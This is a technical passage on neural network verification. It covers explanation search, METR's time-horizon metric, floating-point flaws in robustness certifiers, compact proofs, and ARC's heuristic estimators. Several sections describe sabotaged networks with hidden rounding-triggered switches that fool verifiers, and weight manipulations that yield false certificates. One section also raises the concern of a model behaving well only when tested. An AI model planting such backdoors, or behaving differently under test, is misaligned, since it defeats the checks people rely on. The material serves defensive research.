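When a monotone test has several inputs, its answer changes along a curve or surface instead of at a single point, so bisection does not work as it does with one input. In a square, a yes at the centre implies a yes only for the quarter above and to the right of it. In the other three quarters, at least one input is lower, so the answer may be different. With $d$ inputs, one answer at the centre settles $1/2^d$ of the box.

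Take the two-input network again, and let $x_1$ change by at most $e_1$ and $x_2$ by at most $e_2$. A larger limit can only make the network less safe, so the test is monotone in both limits. Working through the four combinations of ReLU states, as before, shows that the network is safe exactly when

$$e_1+\max(e_1,e_2)<1.2.$$

The pairs $(0.6,0.6)$, $(0.4,0.8)$ and $(0.2,1.0)$ are all on the boundary. None of them is smaller than another in both limits, so there is no single smallest unsafe pair. Bisection with $e_1=e_2$ finds the first pair but gives no information about the others.

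Mapping the whole boundary can take many questions. Suppose there are two limits, each with 1,000 possible values numbered 1 to 1,000, and consider the 1,000 pairs whose numbers add up to 1,001. Moving from one of these pairs to another raises one limit and lowers the other, so the answer for one pair never implies the answer for another. For some monotone tests, the tester therefore has to ask about all 1,000 pairs, while a single limit with 1,000 values would take ten questions. With 784 limits that each have only two possible values, about $3\times10^{234}$ combinations have exactly half of the limits at the higher value, and again the answer for one never implies the answer for another.

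### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function $f$ is an input $x$ for which $f(x)=x$. If $f$ is continuous and maps the interval $[0,1]$ into itself, then $f(x)-x$ is at least zero at 0 and at most zero at 1. Bisection on the sign of $f(x)-x$ therefore finds a fixed point to three decimal digits in the usual ten evaluations.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous function mapping a cube into itself has a fixed point, in every dimension, but it gives no quick way to find one. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that a program that can only evaluate the function needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with both the digits of accuracy and the dimension. In two dimensions, each extra digit multiplies the worst-case number of evaluations by about ten, whereas bisection on a line needs only three or four more.

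On a line, the function moves a point either up or down, and the sign is enough to choose a half. In a square, the function can move a point in any direction, and fixed points may lie on any side of it regardless of that direction. An algorithm can still test a whole piece by checking its boundary. Herbert Wilf's 1978 algorithm for the zeros of a polynomial in the complex plane cuts a rectangle into quarters and follows the polynomial's value around the edge of each one. The number of times that value circles zero equals the number of zeros inside the quarter, so the algorithm can discard every quarter with a count of zero and cut up the rest. Each test requires following the value around an entire boundary, and in more dimensions the boundary itself has many dimensions.

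Halving also works in any number of dimensions if $f$ at least halves the distance between any two points, because each application of $f$ then at least halves the distance to the fixed point.

### Minimal sets of pixels

Elsaleh and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels whose values determine a network's answer, known as formal explanations. This property is monotone, because a set that determines the answer still does so when more pixels are added. But sets of pixels don't lie on a line, and 784 pixels form $2^{784}$ different sets.

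An explanation is minimal if removing any one of its inputs breaks the guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs where both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ are minimal. The usual search starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping an input fixed if the verifier finds a counterexample when it is freed. The result can depend on the order in which inputs are tried, even when every verdict is correct. In the order $x_1,x_2,x_3$, the search frees $x_1$ because the other two are sufficient, then has to keep both and returns $\{x_2,x_3\}$. In the order $x_2,x_3,x_1$, it frees $x_2$ and $x_3$ and returns $\{x_1\}$.

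The example also shows why one can't test each input separately and then free every input that passed. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ can vary safely on its own while the other inputs stay fixed, but if both vary, only $x_3$ is fixed and the guarantee no longer holds.

VeriX+, a program for finding such explanations, can use bisection again because it puts the pixels in order. Whether the next $k$ pixels can be freed together is monotone in $k$, so binary search finds the largest batch that can be freed. This gives the same result as testing one pixel at a time, with fewer verifier calls. The order still determines which minimal set the program finds, and choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

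FAME does not need a preset order. It uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on how far a wrong class's score can exceed the right one's. The bound is a starting value plus a separate worst-case contribution for each pixel. If the starting value is −1.0 and four pixels contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, FAME can free the first three together because the total, −0.1, is still below zero. Adding the fourth would raise it to 0.5. The total accounts for all the freed pixels at once, which avoids the mistake of testing them separately. After each batch, FAME recomputes the bounds and tries to free more pixels.

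The table gives the average number of fixed inputs and the average time, as measured by Boumazouza and colleagues.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

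VeriX+ uses a complete verifier, so the sets in the second and last columns are minimal as long as its queries finish. Their average sizes still differ by up to 29%, and neither search gives the smaller sets on all four networks. By contrast, two bisection searches for the same robustness radius would give overlapping brackets if their answers were correct. A user who treats one of these sets as the only reason for the network's decision is therefore reading too much into it.

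### One axis for the radius

The search for a robustness radius stays one-dimensional because it uses the same limit for every pixel. These limits lie on a single line in the 784-dimensional space of possible limits, and the test has one threshold along that line. The verifier handles the other dimensions within each query, where they add to the computation.

Computing a failure probability involves no such outer search. Boetius and colleagues' method splits the input space itself, so extra input dimensions slow it down directly.

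Reducing all the dimensions to one number also loses information. From a radius of 0.6 for the two-input network, a reader can't tell that $x_2$ alone can change by almost 1.2 without violating the property. But the radius is still a true threshold, because the region for a smaller radius lies inside the region for a larger one.

### Tasks on a single axis

Evaluations of AI systems also often put very different tasks on one axis, with no guarantee that the easier tasks lie inside the harder ones. The best-known example is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually much shorter.

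METR has a model attempt each task in a fixed collection several times, then fits a falling curve to its success rate. According to a note on the modelling assumptions by METR (2026), the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where the fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which $(t/h)^\beta$ equals one quarter.

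This looks like the search for a noise level in the last section, where a success rate crossed a cut-off. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon as the point where a success curve crosses 50%, and they assume that the curve always falls. The assumption concerns averages over tasks of a given length. It doesn't let us infer the result on one task from the result on another, and tasks of equal length differ a great deal. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. We therefore can't tell whether the model can do a 2-hour task from its success on a 3-hour task or its failure on a 90-minute one.

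The point where the curve crosses 50% also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model always completes tidy, well-specified tasks of up to 8 hours, and messy ones of up to 1 hour. Between 1 and 8 hours, its success rate equals the share of tidy tasks. If 60% of the tasks are tidy, the 50% horizon is 8 hours, but if 40% are, it is 1 hour for the same model. The model's true limit is a boundary in at least two dimensions, length and messiness, and the time horizon reduces it to one. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and its own tasks are mostly tidy.

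Running the model more often on the same tasks doesn't help much with this. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the model-task pairs would have had all successes or all failures, but 83% did. If a model always passes or always fails each of ten tasks of similar length, and its underlying success rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and only new tasks can reduce it.

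An experiment in METR's note on modelling shows how a fitted crossing differs from a threshold. The note changes the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeds at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The new record is strictly better, but the 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. In a bracket search with correct answers, replacing failures with successes could never lower the result.

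Equal steps along the axis aren't equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI models with a curve that can bend, and found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, the new estimates were outside METR's published 95% intervals.

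Those intervals are already wide. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR computes the intervals by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. In this report's terms, they are closest to confidence bounds, but the 95% is approximate and assumes that the fitted curve has the right shape.

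Unlike the brackets in bisection, these intervals aren't nested. METR's update enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%. For one version of GPT-4, the estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the previous interval's lower end of 4.0. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the quantity being estimated also changed.

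The human times for the longest tasks are themselves uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision. According to METR's note on modelling, the choice of tasks alone often creates an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction for models from early 2026. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

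By May 2026 METR was warning that this collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. None of these horizons is the upper or lower end of a bracket, because models can fail much shorter tasks and complete longer ones, and a different set of tasks would give a different figure.

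The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In its January update, METR put the doubling time of horizons since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which is expected if an error multiplies all horizons by a similar factor. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time more. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger human experts, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others. ErnestScribbler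 could not test for this without more data from METR.

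## Rounding errors, software bugs and the deployed model

Most of the proofs so far concern a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network is a program that rounds after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, each number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The program can therefore give a different answer from the function, even if the proof about the function is correct.

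### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a network's last step computes the margin as

$$16{,}777{,}216+1-16{,}777{,}216-0.5.$$

The exact result is 0.5, so the answer is right. A program that works from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic should get 16,777,217 from the first addition, but that number needs 25 binary digits, so the program rounds it to 16,777,216. This loses the 1, and the margin comes out as −0.5. If the program subtracts the large number before adding the 1, it gets 0.5.

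Trained networks rarely add such unequal numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, so these errors can change a margin's sign only if the margin is close to zero. But bisection moves towards the sizes where the lowest margin is close to zero. In the two-input network, the lowest margin is twice the remaining distance to the radius. After ten halvings of $[0,1]$, it can still be about 0.002, which is far larger than any rounding error in such a small network. After 24 halvings, it is at most about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1, and rounding can determine its sign.

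Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used bisection to find such cases deliberately. An attack moved a test image across the decision boundary, and bisection along the line back to the original closed in on the crossing. On each of three image classifiers, this produced 30 inputs with false certificates, even though the certifier, from Tobler and colleagues, computes in exact fractions. The Euclidean radii were between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic, however, they were between 0.0004 and 0.009, a range that includes the bracket width of about 0.001 reached by several of the searches described earlier.

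Murray found no false certificates for unmodified test images at the sizes people normally certify for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, but did find some when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at size 0.3. A search found a misclassified image within that distance for 24 of those approved.

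### Certified radii that were too large

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error made two verifiers unsound, using synthetic inputs placed almost exactly at the tested distance from the decision boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, did the same with ordinary test images. They changed each image in very small steps until a digit classifier's answer flipped, measured the distance, and ran a mixed-integer verifier to check whether the network was safe up to that distance. For 1,531 of 9,671 images, the verifier returned a proof of safety even though they had already found a misclassified image at that distance.

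Some of these images may lie just outside the radius, because Jin and colleagues measured the distances in floating-point arithmetic too. For linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16% when they used a stricter measurement that allows for rounding errors, but according to the proofs it should have been zero.

Subtracting a small safety constant from every radius does not always work, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was off by around 1,000. They proposed interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. With three decimal digits, for example, ordinary rounding turns a radius of 2/3 into 0.667, which is too large. Outward rounding gives $[0.666, 0.667]$, and the certifier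 reports the lower end, 0.666. On random linear classifiers, outward rounding reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

### Why outward rounding does not cover the deployed network

Outward rounding gives an interval that contains the real-number result, but the deployed program's result can lie outside it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed this with a sum of 512 ones and a large number, minus the same large number. If the large number is again 16,777,216, every step from left to right is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, so interval arithmetic returns $[512,512]$. A program that starts with the large number and adds the ones one at a time loses each 1 to rounding, so it returns 0 after the subtraction.

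Szász and colleagues built such sums into a digit classifier as hidden switches that trigger wrong behaviour when the program uses a particular precision or order of addition. The effect can depend on details that few people would think to record, such as the batch size. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, one of their networks classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when images arrived one at a time, and 98.11% when they arrived in batches of ten.

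All ten verifier configurations they tested detected that switch, but all ten missed a switch triggered by precision and the switch based on the 512 ones. Missing the 512-ones switch is less alarming in practice, since it never turned on in any of the eight environments they tried. Another switch did turn on in one environment, and six of the ten configurations missed it.

These networks were sabotaged, and nothing here suggests that ordinary training produces such switches. They matter to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to check it. Szász and colleagues offered no verifier that solves the problem, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed and known order of operations. That information is often missing. Networks usually reach a verifier in an exchange format called ONNX. *Floating-Point Neural Network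 Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that this format leaves out many implementation details. According to *TAO* (2025), results in deployed systems also vary because of merged operations and scheduling, and removing this variation makes the systems slower and takes engineering effort.

### Allowing for the rounding error

A certifier can do without the exact order if it has an error bound that holds for every order. When a program multiplies $n$ weights $w_i$ by $n$ inputs $x_i$ and adds up the products, the rounding error is at most

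$$\big((1+u)^n-1\big)\sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

apart from a minute extra term for results very close to zero. Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. For the sum with 512 ones, which has 514 terms, the bound is about 1,028. That easily covers the actual error of 512.

Murray's certifier builds on bounds of this kind. Let $\hat g(x_0)$ be the margin that the program computes at the original input, and $L$ a proved Lipschitz constant of the real-number margin. The certifier approves size $e$ if

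$$\hat g(x_0)-L\,e-E_0-E_e>0$$

for every wrong class. $E_0$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and $E_e$ bounds it at every input within distance $e$. Both terms are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the real-number network. The argument has to pass from the program to the function at one input and back to the program at the other. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

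The table shows the share of test images or records that Murray could certify, first for the real-number network and then for the 32-bit program. In the last column, a 64-bit run of the same network replaces some worst-case error bounds with measurements.

| Task | Size | Real numbers | 32-bit program | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
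| Particle physics | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the task. A network of the same design, trained on handwritten characters, lost only about one percentage point. The CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the change to be certified, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, but it approved nothing on the sabotaged networks.

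It also approves nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where $u$ is $2^{-11}$. For a sum of 784 products, the bound allows an error of 47% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. The theory covers any order of additions under standard rounding, which addresses part of the objection by Szász and colleagues. It does not cover merged operations, special hardware kernels or low-precision accelerators.

Other verifiers also account for rounding, but they verify fewer images. Murray tested ERAN, whose 32-bit analysis verified 90% of the digits but at most 0.02% of the images on each of four other classifiers. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the many verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout.

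One could also verify the program's code directly. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct verdicts they knew. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3% and gave no verdict on the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. One of the test programs computes SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which never decreases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A bisection that relied on the computed values rising with $x$ would therefore use a test that isn't quite monotone.

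The test for the robustness radius does not have this problem, because every 32-bit input within a smaller distance is also within any larger one. To raise the lower end of the bracket, the verifier has to prove that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error, not just zero. If rounding can change the two-input network's margin by at most 0.001, the lower end can rise to at most 0.5995. Lowering the upper end requires a counterexample on which the deployed program itself fails.

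### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and they also have ordinary bugs. To discourage wrong verdicts, the annual competition awards 10 points for a correct one and subtracts 150 for a wrong one, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the same penalty for the 2025 round. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a counterexample has to produce a valid one. A false proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample, and if none does, the proof counts as correct.

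The organisers check counterexamples by running the network, which raises the rounding problem again. In earlier rounds, they accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region. Suppose a query asks about the two-input network at size 0.59995, where it is safe. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit a failing input at distance 0.6, and both this counterexample and another tool's proof would count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against another tool's proof.

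Some wrong results are easy to explain. Agate, a new tool in 2026, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug. Another tool, SobolBox, reports a property as proved if its search over sampled inputs finds no violation. These results are unsound, according to the tool's own description. Such a "proof" is only a heuristic estimate, so it doesn't justify raising the lower end in a bracket search.

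Tobler and colleagues found more serious faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier used power iteration and added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length before rescaling, to avoid dividing by zero. If the length is only $10^{-10}$, the rescaled vector has length 0.09 instead of 1, and further rounds shrink it more. In a tiny example of this kind, the program computed a Lipschitz constant about 6% too low, and smaller weights can make the error much larger.

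Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubling those in the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at size 1.58, but an attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. A separate bug made the certifier certify any input with equal scores for all classes as robust at every size, although such an input is on the decision boundary.

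### Checking the answer instead of the verifier

Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample. A proof can come with a certificate, which is a record that a much simpler program can check. For the two-input network at size 0.5, branch and bound needed three final parts, and a certificate would list those parts with a short calculation for each. In the part where both ReLUs are on, a failure would mean $1.2-2x_1\le0$, but $x_1\le0.5$ throughout the region. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives $1.2\le1$, which is false, so this part contains no failure.

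The checker only has to confirm that the parts cover the whole region and that each calculation ends in a contradiction. It can do this in exact fractions, without relying on the code that chose the splits or found the multipliers. But the certificate needs an entry for every final part, and a hard query can have millions of parts. Unless the certificate includes extra terms for rounding, it proves safety only for the network computed in exact real arithmetic.

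If the certification method is simpler, one can verify the certifier itself. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language whose tools automatically check that code meets its specification. Their proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices that they did not prove in Dafny. Computing the Lipschitz bounds in exact fractions took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. After that, each image took about 8 milliseconds. The share of certified images was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than with the unverified program.

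Murray later reduced the 19 hours to about 20 seconds on a newer laptop, with a second certifier that computes in 64-bit arithmetic and keeps track of the rounding error. The first certifier's code was checked with Dafny, but its guarantee covers only a network that computes with real numbers, without rounding. The second certifier's guarantee covers the 32-bit program, and a proof assistant checked its theory, but its Python code is unverified.

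### What to report with a bracket

Someone who publishes a certified bracket should state:

- The arithmetic. Does the proof cover the real-number network or the rounded program, and in which number format? Did the verifier use exact fractions, outward rounding or neither?
- The hardware and software that run the deployed network, including library versions, batch size and whether the order of operations is fixed.
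- The verifier's version, settings and time limit, and whether a separate program checked its proofs. The counterexample behind the upper end should be available for others to run.
- The region: the original input, the way of measuring size, the permitted range of each input, and whether the proof covers all real values or only those that an 8-bit image can contain.
- The precision of the two ends, with the lower one rounded down and the upper one rounded up. To three decimals, $[0.5996, 0.6004]$ becomes $[0.599, 0.601]$. Ordinary rounding would print it as $[0.600, 0.600]$.

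## Proved bounds and heuristic estimates for large models

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million weights, while large language models can have trillions. Developers also usually want to know how a model behaves beyond a small region around one input, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions across everything that users type. Complete verifiers can't be used to answer such questions, because verification is NP-complete and often fails in practice even on tiny transformers. Researchers have looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how a network works, and for ways to estimate a network's properties from its weights without a proof.

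### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate a small transformer is over all its possible inputs. The transformer had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and its task was to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

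There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them and counting the correct answers, but this proof is very long. A compact proof uses less arithmetic and gives only a lower bound. Its first part is a general argument, written once, that a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. Its second part is a run of that calculation on one network's weights. The run accounts for nearly all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

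To shorten the calculation, the researchers first worked out how the network finds the largest number in its input. A transformer's attention is the weight it gives to each part of its input. In this network, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and the network copies the number that receives the most attention. With the input 5, 12, 60, 33, nearly all the attention goes to 60.

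The middle-sized proof relies on attention averaging over its inputs. If the network is correct on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be correct on the inputs that mix them. For example, the proof covers 5, 12, 60, 33 by checking 5, 5, 60, 33 and 12, 12, 60, 33, among others. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter proofs avoid checking these cases by assuming the worst case for all sufficiently small numbers at once, or by replacing a matrix with a simpler one plus an error bound.

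The table shows averages over the 151 networks, as measured by Gross and colleagues.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% (exact) | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, shared terms bounded separately | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, two matrices simplified | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 0.0003% | 4 million |

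The drop from 70% to 35% occurs because the proof bounds two terms separately even though they share a variable, which is also why interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. Gross and colleagues correct this by moving the shared part from one term to the other before taking any minimum, which doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Even 95.3% is a weak result for this network. Testing a few thousand random inputs would usually give a confidence bound above that with very little work. The proof has no chance of error, but it allows failures on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it can't rule out rare failures, which are the kind sampling is least useful for finding.

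Larger networks would be harder because of size and noise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces instead of 64 numbers, the cubic proof would have on the order of $10^{14}$ cases, even for a single layer. As for noise, when Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, and the proved accuracy was worthless. A hundred errors of 0.01 each add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if the signs are random. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it includes a reason why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists.

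The method can also be used to test explanations of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a researcher can convert an explanation into a proof and check how tight the resulting bound is. On the small transformers, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so even a bound too poor to serve as a guarantee is informative about the explanation. The paper also lists further work on compact proofs from 2024 and 2025.

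### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggested dealing with the noise by replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic ones for the typical case. Their funder, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), has pursued this idea for years. Its estimators treat quantities inside a network as unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think they are related.

For example, the two-input network fails when its two ReLUs add up to at least 1.2, which happens 24% of the time if both inputs are uniform between $-1$ and $1$. If we compute the distribution of each ReLU correctly but treat the two as independent, we get an estimate of 21.7%. This is close, even though the ReLUs depend on each other because they share both inputs. But the same assumption gives a 1% chance that both ReLUs exceed 1.1 at once, which is impossible because $x_1$ would have to be above 1.1 and it is at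 most 1.

Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is $10^{-18}$, and a tester can estimate it from about three million samples instead of $10^{18}$. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

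ARC proposes correcting such errors with advice, a description of structure in the network that the estimator should take into account. The estimator would revise its estimate if given advice that the three conditions share a cause. ARC conjectures that there is such structure to describe whenever the default assumption fails badly. Until the estimator receives that advice, its estimate may be far off, and a researcher at ARC concedes that an estimator of this kind "could have terrible performance". Because the estimate is heuristic, it can't move either end of a bracket.

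Sampling comes with a stated error probability, but ARC's main worry is a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test. ARC therefore wants estimators that never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network with $n$-bit inputs outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested, and a default analysis of its weights predicts an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The estimator ARC wants would return only $100/2^n$ without a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. If the network does always output 1, this estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies that reason.

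ARC calls estimates of this kind "mechanistic", though it says it can't define the word formally. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if the estimator is given advice no longer than roughly the network itself.

### Rare outputs

Sampling is unreliable when the output is rare. If an output has a chance of one in 100 million per request, a test with a million random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it, and the natural estimate of its probability is then zero. A model that answers a billion requests would still produce it about ten times.

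*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares alternatives on small transformers. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the output, then corrects for the bias. If an input is drawn 10,000 times as often as usual and triggers the output, it counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a simple probability distribution to numbers inside the network, and computes the probability of the rare output under that distribution.

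The table gives the average error scores (lower is better) for two of the models over eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text.

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every case | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation, simple version | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation, better version | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, gradient-based | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 3.29 | 3.16 |

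Importance sampling did best on average, although the best version varied with the model and the kind of text. Extrapolation was less accurate but, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, still beat naive sampling.

This ranking needs caution when the goal is to rule out a rare disaster. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. It also needs the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real users. Extrapolation mostly overestimates in language models, because it transforms the network's internal numbers so that they are uncorrelated and then treats them as independent, although uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other.

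The paper's own method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. A few thousand samples per stage are enough to roughly estimate each stage's probability. The method still relies on the program finding inputs that get from one stage to the next.

### How far the estimators have got

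ARC's strongest result is for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a ReLU network with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the network. The algorithm starts from the input distribution and approximates the distribution of each layer in turn, tracking the main ways each distribution departs from a normal one.

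For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling to an error of about $\varepsilon$ takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The new algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, under some conditions on how small $\varepsilon$ is. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't tuned it to the hardware. With as much arithmetic as $N$ samples would take, it also sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

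*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) fully proves that its estimates have a small squared error on average over random networks. The proofs do not bound the error for any particular network, and they do not cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

Trained networks have been much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 10 weights and a list of two numbers is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC derived this from the weights. The line where the network's answer switches is tilted very slightly from the correct line, and the network fails on inputs in the thin wedge between the two. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 weights. In one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time,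 ARC identified several units that track running maximums and used the idea to build a better network by hand. But it still couldn't estimate the original network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

Studying a network's finished weights may never be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it. An estimator could find no structure to use in a network scrambled this way. ARC plans to avoid this problem by recording structure as it appears during training, but it doesn't yet have a single nontrivial example of this that it fully understands.

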